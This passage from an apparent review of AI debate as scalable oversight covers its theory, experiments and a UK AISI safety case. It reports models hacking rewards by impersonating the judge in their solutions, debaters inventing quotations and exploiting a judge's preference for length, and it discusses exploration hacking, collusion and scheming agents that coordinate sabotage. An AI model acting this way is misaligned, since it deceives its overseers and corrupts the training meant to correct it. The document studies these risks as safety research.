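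With that way of counting, a judge with a constant number of reads does benefit from longer debates, because different coin flips lead it to read different parts of the transcript. Longer debates then require more coin flips. In Drucker's version, the judge uses log₂ s flips plus a much smaller term, where s is the size of the original judge's circuit. For 10^18 gates, the main term is about 60, which is also the number of bits Bob would need to point to a gate.

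As in the 1995 version, the debaters use an error-correcting code and Alice ends with a coded proof. If Alice's claim is false, Drucker's code lets an honest Bob force a transcript that differs in a constant fraction of its bits from every transcript the original judge would accept.

### Can debaters with limited computing power do this?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether logarithmic reading would still be enough if the debaters had limited computing power. The answer partly depends on where the circuit comes from. If the circuit solves the original problem directly, Alice only has to run it once and Bob only has to check her values. Both tasks take time roughly proportional to the circuit's size, so ordinary computers could easily do them for a circuit with a million gates.

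For PSPACE problems in general, the circuit only computes the verdict on an earlier debate, which the honest debater must win first. In the factoring example from 2020, Bob loses because he cannot find the divisor that would refute Alice's claim. Alice can then write out every step of the judge's reasoning correctly, so Bob has no false gate to point to. Cross-examination only guarantees that the judge reaches the verdict the full transcript supports, which in this case is wrong.

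The protocol also requires the debaters to know the judge's procedure, since Alice has to write out each step of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask what would happen if the judge were a large language model or another system whose steps the debaters could not write out. They also ask whether real debates between language models would show the logarithmic growth the theory predicts.

### Bits and human judgements

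Each bit the judge reads from a transcript is just a 0 or 1 that one of the debaters wrote. In the gate-checking protocol, the judge uses up to 60 of these bits as the address of a gate and three more to check a rule such as "and". A computer could do these steps faster and more reliably than a person. The judge never decides whether an argument is convincing or a contract clause is fair. If a person misread each bit 1% of the time, independently, they would have about a 53% chance of reading all 63 correctly. After a mistake in the address, they would probably check a gate that Alice had got right and rule in her favour.

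Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the number of bits the judge reads as the amount of work human oversight takes. That would be accurate if the hard part of oversight were finding and reading bits. But in their model, everyone already knows a circuit for the problem or for judging a debate about it. If the problem depended on human judgement, one of the gates would have to be a person, and the judge could not check that person's answer against a truth table for "and" or "or".

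The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which Bob points to one step of a program, allows such gates. If the disputed step is a question to a person, the judge must collect the question's text from the transcript before passing it on. A question of 1,000 characters is 8,000 bits, so settling the dispute takes thousands of reads and one judgement. The protocol's honest debaters have limited computing power, so it partly answers the question left open in 2026, for computations that they can write out in full.

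The two quantities can also grow at different rates. In the table, l is the length of one question to a person, T is the number of steps in the program, ε is the fraction of wrong answers the computation can tolerate, and ρ and d are the sensitivity and depth of an argument. The entry for Chen and colleagues is for their most efficient protocol for robust computations.

| Protocol | Judge's reading or running time | Human judgements |
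|---|---|---|
| Checking one gate (February 2026) | log₂(size) + 3 reads | None in the model |
| Pointing to one step of a program (2023) | Time proportional to l log T | A constant number |
| Chen and colleagues, with one prover (July 2026) | Time roughly proportional to n + 1/ε | Proportional to 1/ε |
| Li and colleagues, with random subclaims (October 2026) | Not counted | About ρ^d |

Li and colleagues' lower bound of about ρ^d applies to the number of judgements that Bob and the judge look up between them, so reading the transcript more efficiently would not reduce it. Their checker can see the entire tree of subclaims without looking anything up. For an argument with ρ = 4 and ten levels, it still needs about a million single-bit judgements to be right 99% of the time.

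## 2018 to 2026: which party the experiments varied

An experiment on debate can strengthen the debaters, change the judge or lengthen the exchange. The theorems mostly describe strong debaters before a judge with a fixed procedure, so the experiments closest to them optimise the debaters and keep the judge fixed. In several of these, accuracy rose or held steady under debate but fell when a single system optimised against the same judge. But most of the debates lasted three rounds or fewer, and in the early experiments the judge usually lacked information rather than computing power.

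### A frozen classifier and near-perfect debaters

In the 2018 image experiment by Irving and colleagues, two debaters claimed different digits and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to a fixed classifier. The classifier had learned to identify digits from randomly chosen nonzero pixels, and the debater whose digit it rated more likely won.

The debaters were search programs that ran 10,000 rollouts before each move. A rollout is a simulated continuation of the game, scored by the judge. With six pixels, nine possible lies and three games per lie, this comes to about 1.6 million rollouts per image. Because the programs could query the judge freely, Irving and colleagues treat them as a model of debaters at the limit.

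The table gives the classifier's accuracy on random pixels and the percentage of debates that the honest debater won.

| Pixels | Random pixels | Debate, liar can switch digits | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Each row has a single judge, so the gains within a row come from the debaters and the rules. Requiring the liar to name a digit first accounts for about half of the gain with six pixels and more than two thirds with four. Without this requirement, the liar can switch to whichever wrong digit the revealed pixels resemble.

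The difference between the rows does not isolate the effect of a longer debate, because Irving and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each number of pixels. The six-pixel debate therefore had a different judge as well as two more moves. The experiment also had no debaters of intermediate strength, so it does not show how accuracy changes as debaters improve.

### Hidden stories: more knowledge, not more computing power

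In 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so it was hard to arrange a debate between systems more capable than the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge could not see, so that their extra knowledge would stand in for better reasoning. Later experimenters did this with QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The debaters read the story, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted.

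*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI debaters on these questions. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael recalls hiring half of New York University's debate team. The baseline was consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is equally likely to be right or wrong. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, although the debates were only 68% as long.

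Accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy with the more skilled human debaters. Michael and colleagues attribute 46% of the errors in human debates to mistakes by the honest side, which should become rarer as debaters improve. In human consultancy, 52% of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, something more skilled consultants should do more often. But people and language models differ in many ways besides debating skill.

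In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models for all the debaters, which let them vary skill more finely. Debates had three rounds and at most 900 words, and a tool marked which quotations appeared in the story. The table shows the judges' accuracy with the most persuasive debaters.

| Help for the judge | Language model as judge | Human judge |
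|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues varied the strength of debaters by using four language models and optimising their arguments. One method was best-of-N sampling, in which a debater drafts N arguments and a second model picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. The judge was always GPT-4-Turbo, and its accuracy rose when debaters were more persuasive but fell when consultants were. GPT-4-Turbo's skill as a debater levelled off after 16 drafts, so the experiment covers a limited range of optimisation. The choice of model also mattered more than the optimisation, and models differ in more than persuasiveness.

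These results are evidence about stronger debaters before a fixed judge, but this judge is weak in a different way from the judge in the theorems. The judge in the 2018 theorem sees the whole question and could answer it alone with enough time, whereas a judge who has not read a story cannot work out why a character left her ship, however long it thinks. Khan and colleagues made their non-expert judge an expert by showing it the story, which raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy to 92.5% without improving its reasoning. They acknowledge that their strong and weak parties differ only in access to information.

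The debaters in such an experiment also retrieve evidence, which the theorems do not require. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the judge saw the arguments without the quotations, and that it was higher with the quotations alone than with both. Hiding the story from the judge is closer to the limit on reading in the 2026 work on debate query complexity, where the judge inspects only part of the question. But in that work the judge's own procedure determines which parts it inspects, whereas the debaters select what a QuALITY judge sees.

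*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the benefit persists when nothing is hidden from the judge. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated before four judges, from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the judge could not see an article that the debaters could. The other six included mathematics, logic and questions about images.

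Debate beat consultancy on every task. On the tasks with a hidden article, it also beat a judge answering alone without the article, but not a judge who could read it. On the other tasks, it gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Stronger debaters improved accuracy, though less than in earlier studies. Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because half of the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. They also note that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only after the debaters have converged in training, and they had not trained theirs to debate.

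### Training debaters against a frozen judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael did train their debaters, again on stories hidden from the judge. They first trained a judge to give calibrated probabilities. Michael explains in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in the earlier work had believed consultants about 90% of the time. Such a judge is right only about half the time if half the consultants argue for wrong answers, so comparing debate with consultancy makes debate look better than it should. With the calibrated judge, debate was the only protocol in which the judge's accuracy rose significantly as the debaters improved.

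Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, also removed the hidden text. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The same network plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. Alice's reward is the fraction of the judge's eight votes that she wins, and Bob's is the rest. In the baseline, the judge rules on Alice's solution without hearing from Bob. Neither version uses the correct answers in training, so the experimenters could use them to measure whether the judge was being fooled.

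In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed well correlated with the correct answers for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

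| Training signal | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain at the peak is only two percentage points. The larger practical benefit is that the designers don't need to know when to stop training, which would require an answer key. The judge solved 66.7% of the new problems on its own, so the trained model ended up clearly stronger than its supervisor.

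In early runs with no limit on the length of critiques, however, Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Training the debaters therefore improved the outcome only after the designers had stopped them from exploiting the judge's preference for length. An error-free judge would not need such a limit.

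It is less clear whether the critic must learn too. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 with best-of-N sampling in place of training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and an open-weight model judged them with a single-token verdict. Without a critic, choosing solutions the judge rated highly lowered accuracy on programming problems. Adding a critic prevented the decline, but selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference.

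In the preliminary DeepMind experiments, by contrast, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, which suggests that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. These results may be compatible, because picking the best of 20 solutions applies much less pressure than a full training run. A critic's improvement may matter only once the proposer has learned to fool the original critic, a possible explanation given in the best-of-N study itself. That study's main analysis covered only 28 selected questions.

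### Changing the judge

Khan and colleagues also had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the debates that GPT-4-Turbo had judged. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge for every debater. Since the debaters and rules were the same, this supports the claim that better judges reach better verdicts. That claim differs from the 2018 theorem, under which a weak judge can be enough when the debaters are strong.

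A high score with a strong judge model therefore does not test the theorem. The judge may answer correctly without help, and even a large gain from debate might depend on abilities that a weaker judge lacks. An informative test must use a judge that often fails alone and compare the judge's accuracy with and without the debate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues made this comparison with many judges. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of at most 100 words. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and no text was hidden. The table shows how often judges chose the correct statement.

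| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 are not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest final accuracy, but it was already right 93% of the time before it read the debate. People's accuracy rose the most but ended only moderately above the 50% expected by chance.

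Carro and colleagues also arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, but gave the models in the table no such belief. When the experimenters instructed models to hold false beliefs in half of the cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but GPT-5.2 gained only one point. The different starting beliefs may therefore account for part of the apparent difference between people and models.

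Adding judges is another way to strengthen the judging side. When Carro and colleagues pooled two of their experiments with human judges, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. Majority voting in groups raised this to 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident judges raised it to 65.3%. Increasing a panel of language-model judges from three to seven made no significant difference.

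Weak judges may also do better with less confrontation. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models try to settle their disagreement step by step. With the same two models each time, the weakest judge scored 6.3 percentage points higher under the cooperative format, while two stronger judges scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower.

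### Adding rounds

Khan and colleagues extended their debates to six rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed about the same, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly after the second round. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues also found that the number of turns had little effect.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates with and without rebuttals. A proposer solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Where debate helped, the whole gain came from the critic's opening statement. Judges reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

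These results do not contradict the theory, in which extra statements matter because some questions cannot be settled without them. If one critique exposes the error in a program, a second adds nothing. These studies changed only the number of rounds and kept the same questions. To see the effect the theorem predicts, experimenters would have to make the questions harder as they add rounds.

In the 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues found one case where an extra turn helped. They weakened the judge by disabling its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. This models limited computing time more closely than hiding the story does, because the judge has the same information and the same trained network but less opportunity to work through the problem. With this judge, letting Alice reply to Bob's critique kept the verdicts more reliable and raised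 her accuracy on new problems almost to the level reached with the standard judge and no reply. Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no benefit from the reply.

This resembles the theoretical trade-off in which a weaker judge needs more statements, but nothing in the experiment corresponds to a level of the polynomial hierarchy. The debaters' behaviour was also far from the honest play the theory describes. In the two-turn version with the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. When Alice could reply, she used capital letters and accused Bob, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics.

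In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, adding a reply raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. To check whether the gains came merely from generating more text, the group gave a lone proposer enough private reasoning to match the longest debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra reasoning did better on the proofs. More computation by one debater and more exchanges between two are therefore different resources in practice, as they are in the theorems.

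### Designs that change several things at once

In 2023, Anthropic described a version of debate in which the debaters learned by self-play and the judge trained extensively on questions with known answers. If accuracy improves after both have learned, the final score alone cannot show whether the debaters became more informative or the judge became better at reading them. Holding either one fixed at an earlier stage of training would separate the two effects.

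Elasky and colleagues' comparison between models has a similar difficulty, because each of their five pairings combines a different debater with a different judge, and the pairings cover two kinds of task. Debate improved verdicts in three pairings by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, and made no difference in the other two. The gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge does not explain the difference. Debate helped with Qwen3.5-122B, which solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge, but not with Qwen3.5-35B, which solved 13.2 points more than its own judge.

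Elasky and colleagues found that a better predictor was whether the critic could recognise wrong solutions more reliably than the judge could alone. The judge also had to check the critic's claims. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge had done its own checking for 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but for only 16% to 31% with one. The researchers regard this as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

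In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues keep the debate format fixed, following the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, and vary the models that debate and judge. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, the main comparison between protocols also fixes the skill gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. The judge then has to improve whenever the debaters do, so the comparison does not describe the limit in which only the debaters improve.

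### Strong debaters, a weak judge and a long debate

The combination that the 2018 theorem describes has had the least testing. The table lists the longest exchange in each of the main experiments.

| Experiment | How the debaters were strengthened | What limited the judge | Longest exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Search against the judge | Saw only a few pixels | 6 moves |
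| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Best-of-N sampling | Could not see the story | 6 rounds |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Choice of a stronger model | Weaker model | 2 rounds of speeches |
| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | Best-of-N sampling | Weaker model, no reasoning | 3 turns |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Weaker model, reasoning restricted in some runs | 3 turns |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Choice of a stronger model | Lay people or weaker models | 3 turns each |

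Both experiments with six moves or rounds hid information from the judge. Where the judge saw the whole problem and the debaters trained against that judge, the exchange ended after a solution, a critique and a reply. The 2020 debates that revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments did follow disputes into narrower claims, but the debaters were people, not AI systems in training.

None of the experiments in the table increases the number of rounds with the size of the question, and in the language experiments the judge can read the entire transcript. Khan and colleagues note that under the stricter original proposal, the judge should be able to settle a whole debate by judging one small part of it. A direct test would keep the judge and the length of each message fixed, and increase the number of rounds as problems of one kind get larger.

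Such a test would be expensive with Arcadia Alignment's method. Generating 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique already takes more than 52,000 model calls per question and costs about $500. Another turn with 20 options would raise this to more than a million calls, or about $10,000 at the same price per call. Reinforcement learning avoids listing every branch, but each added turn gives the debaters another chance to exploit the judge, as Bob did when he could write critiques of any length.

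## 2025 and 2026: the limit of training in safety arguments

The debate theorems describe debaters that already play well, but a real system will play well only if training teaches it to. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at UK AISI (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained through debate. A safety case is the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. Buhl and colleagues call theirs a sketch and do not think current techniques could make it convincing.

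### Asymptotic guarantees

The sketch uses what Buhl and colleagues call an "asymptotic guarantee", an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment, where the system mostly behaves as its developers intend. In this argument, training goes to the limit. As training continues, the debaters should approach an equilibrium, where neither can raise its average payoff by changing its policy. A policy is the way a trained network plays every debate.

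Training can approach this limit without the debaters gaining computing power. A small network might reach an equilibrium among the policies it can represent and still be unable to find a divisor of a 600-digit number. A larger network might be able to find the divisor, but its developers might stop training it long before it debated well. The judge and the debate's length can be the same in both cases.

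UK AISI's alignment research agenda of May 2025 uses the term more broadly, for proofs that a system will meet some specification if the process that produces it has "enough resources", such as training time, network capacity and the quality of human data. This definition therefore allows human judgement to improve, whereas the debate theorems hold the judge fixed. But a proof that assumes good enough human data does not show that anyone has such data.

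According to Resolution, a research organisation that Irving and others founded in 2026, theorists have proved guarantees of this kind for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution wants to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training, and then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as possible. It does not plan to prove the guarantees for neural networks themselves.

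### The debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for about 12 hours on a task that would take people one to two weeks, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. They mainly consider the danger of sabotage, such as a paper with invented results. They assume the agent is only slightly better than people and exclude questions about values.

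The argument that the agent will not cause unacceptable harm has four parts.

| Claim | Whom or what it concerns | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought play close to an equilibrium. | The debaters and the training method | The debaters may have left better strategies untried. |
| Close to equilibrium, few answers are wrong. | The debate rules and the judge | Judges may make systematic errors. |
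| The error rate stays low after deployment. | The agent, as training continues | Updates must come often enough. |
| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm. | The setting in which the agent works | The agent may coordinate its errors. |

### Whether training reaches equilibrium

To support the first claim, a developer would have to show that debaters with realistic computing power can play close to equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues, who had prover-estimator debate in mind, ask that Bob need at most polynomially more computing power than Alice. The developer would also have to show that training has levelled off at the right policies. It can instead settle at a local equilibrium, where no small change of policy helps either debater, even though a very different policy would do much better.

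Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that training would find the right equilibrium. Algorithms can quickly solve similar games that are small enough to write out as a table, but debate is far too large for that. It is also hard to tell when training has levelled off. For an argument with ten levels, the 2025 theorem on prover-estimator debate requires each debater to be within a few billionths of its best payoff, and a training curve could look flat well before then. One commenter on the safety case expected instead that debaters would always improve with further training, so nobody would know when they were good enough.

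Training may also stop short of equilibrium because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training does not reinforce them. For example, Bob might conceal a good counterargument by never using it in training. His results would then stop improving, and the developers could mistake this for equilibrium. This could happen even with a perfect judge, because the judge would never hear the counterargument.

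The safety case therefore requires "exploration guarantees", which are evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. One idea is to stop training Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, Bob probably had few good replies left to find. Such evidence would also count against collusion, because a debater who deliberately overlooks an opponent's mistake gives up reward. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to obtain robust guarantees and describe this as a major gap.

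They hope the problem is easier than detecting hidden goals, since reward is easier to define than scheming. A commenter doubted this. A complete solution would ensure that an AI system reveals anything it knows that people could verify, and the commenter thought this might be almost as hard as alignment itself.

### Good human input

Even perfect training does not guarantee a good equilibrium. Developers cannot check most of the answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary computation, M, in which a judge rules on every path through all possible arguments and counterarguments. M would require too much computation to run. The claim that few answers are wrong then depends on debate close to equilibrium giving almost the same answers as M, and on M's answers remaining mostly true after small disturbances.

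Better debaters and longer training can bring debate closer to M, but they do not make M right. To conclude that M is right, Buhl and colleagues need a separate assumption of "good human input", meaning that human judgement rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge.

Irving gives an example from Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A program trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that work against weak play, and then loses badly to a strong player. The program is already very good at the task its training rewarded, so more training would not help unless the opponent improved too. A fixed judge with systematic errors creates the same danger, since debaters can learn to exploit those errors.

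In the safety case, the judge during training is usually a model that imitates people. The model may imitate them inaccurately, which adds to the errors people make themselves. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, so they are concerned about systematic ones. A developer could hold trial debates in mathematics, where the answers are known, but people who judge mathematics well may judge other subjects badly. In those subjects, the developer could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how small the errors would have to be.

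A commenter asked why anyone would need debate if human input is already good. A co-author replied that human input is assumed to be good only on what the judge must decide. A person may be able to assess a criticism they would never have thought of, or one small subclaim from an argument too large to follow. Debate could therefore extend good judgement to questions that people cannot answer directly.

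A judge who assessed every subclaim correctly would still accept some false arguments, because a debater can shift the meaning of a word between subclaims, as with "the iceberg" in the 2020 debates. Prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, has no check against this. The error then lies in M's structure, so a wiser judge at the bottom of the tree would not remove it.

Buhl and colleagues chose AI research partly because they expected people to be less biased about it than about moral or emotional questions. Irving has since pointed to a bias in this field, writing that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work." Many organisations plan to use oversight protocols for automated safety research, so this bias would affect the judgements they depend on most.

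### A judge who is right only in some domain

People may judge familiar questions well and others badly, without knowing which ones they judge badly. Wei Dai raised this problem in the comments on UK AISI's online version of the safety case. He worried that debaters would lead people, or models of people, into questions unlike any they had considered. People handle such questions through philosophy, which is slow, and once they accept a bad philosophical argument it is hard to talk them out of it.

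Irving suggested replacing some human judgements with formal theories, which he argued could be useful without being entirely right, as Newtonian physics is. Wei Dai replied that a debate system using Newtonian physics to settle every question about physics would do well on falling apples and badly on particles moving close to the speed of light. If nobody could say where the theory stopped working, an adversary could choose questions on which it failed. Wei Dai thought philosophical theories had this problem, because people can see that the theories fail on some questions but cannot formally describe where they succeed.

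In his reply, Irving considers a hard case in which people have only theory A, which works in a limited domain, while AI systems have discovered a better theory B that people cannot reach even with debate. People may still know the range of energies and distances over which they have tested theory A. A debater can then argue that a question falls outside that range and that theory A does not settle it. The system would decline to answer, and people would not learn what theory B could tell them. Irving calls this a "capability cap". He accepts that it would be disastrous if survival depended on theory B, for instance in a contest between AI systems, but he thinks there is a reasonable chance that it does not.

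The reply is strongest where the limits of a theory are easy to measure. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by less than 1% at a tenth of the speed of light, but gives less than a third of the true value at nine tenths. A judge who knows the speeds at which people have tested the formula can tell when a question goes beyond them. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how far a philosophical question is from the ones people judge well. A dishonest debater would also claim that the question is within the range people judge well, so the judge has to be reliable about where that range ends. Wei Dai answered that decision theory, one of his examples, is far more confusing than Irving's account implies.

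Another commenter distinguished questions whose answers take a lot of computation to find from questions with no correct answer, such as some in ethics, where people have to decide what they want. On this view, debate has trouble with the first kind in technical subjects too, and it is not meant to settle questions that have no correct answer.

### Errors after training

An agent close to equilibrium in training may behave differently after deployment, because it meets new questions or was only pretending to be honest. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training it while it is in use. Debates assess every answer and action, and the developers update the agent after every k decisions. The same judge supplies the reward, so the agent is still under pressure to be honest, but this training does not remove any systematic errors in the judge's verdicts.

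They suggest a bound on the total harm that shows the effect of both. Let r be the most harm that one decision can cause, T the number of decisions, and ε′ the fraction of wrong answers close to equilibrium. Leaving out constant factors, the bound is

r × k × √T + r × ε′ × T.

The first term comes from adapting to new conditions, and the second from the errors that remain at equilibrium. If k is 10 and ε′ is 1%, the terms are equal after a million decisions. After 100 million, the second is ten times as large. As training continues, the first term therefore becomes negligible per decision, while the second stays at 1% of r.

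Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each error can do. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error and ask how many bad actions sabotage would require. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run, each has a 1% chance of being bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about one in five million. The company would also hold several debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passed all of them.

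A scheming agent would not make its errors independently. Over 100 runs of 1,000 actions each, an average error rate of 1% allows 1,000 bad actions, enough to fill one entire run. In UK AISI's agenda, this concentration of errors is the worst case, since learning theory normally treats the remaining failures as random. Frequent updates leave less time for a burst of errors, and resetting the datacentre makes it harder to spread a plan over several runs. But copies of one model might coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike. The argument fails where a few bad actions are enough to cause a catastrophe, and Buhl and colleagues have only early ideas about how to extend it.

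### The research agenda in late 2026

Theorists have made the most progress on the claim that few answers are wrong close to equilibrium. When Buhl and colleagues wrote the safety case, prover-estimator debate was still unpublished. Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol offers guarantees for every question instead of on average, if arguments are stable enough. Their result does not show that training will find the honest strategy. Lechner and colleagues argue that oversight research should centre on learning, because a protocol that can certify the answer to a problem may still give an AI system no way to learn to solve it.

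In 2026, Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody could yet prove that this kind of oversight would work reliably, even in a toy model of an AI system with superhuman heuristics. He also said obfuscated arguments still had no good solution. Current models can argue for only a few turns before their accuracy falls, so he does not expect experiments on them to reveal every problem that stronger debaters would create.

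Irving left UK AISI for family reasons and founded Resolution with researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. They launched it as Sequent in June 2026 and renamed it about two weeks later. One of its research topics is "reachable equilibria", the question of which equilibria training will find. Resolution's founders write that debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them.

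In July, Resolution received a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Its chief executive called the grant the funder's largest for technical AI safety (Pirate Wires, 2026). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that help with the research. Its founders argue that theory suits automation because a computer can check a proof, but they are not confident that automation will work in time. Choosing the right definitions and experiments takes judgement, and mistakes there can be very hard to catch.

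Combining the results takes judgement too. Buhl and colleagues hope that several independent arguments could together make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault in a new AI system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten use the same honesty test, and that test has a 10% chance of not detecting the fault, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%. Studies by copies of one model may share many such weaknesses, and their human reviewers may share others.

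Debate does not yet solve this problem. The protocols start from an agreed rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote, but the difficulty in assessing a body of safety research is working out how the studies depend on one another. Debaters could argue about that too, but the judge would then have to decide how much two studies have in common, and experts may disagree about this.
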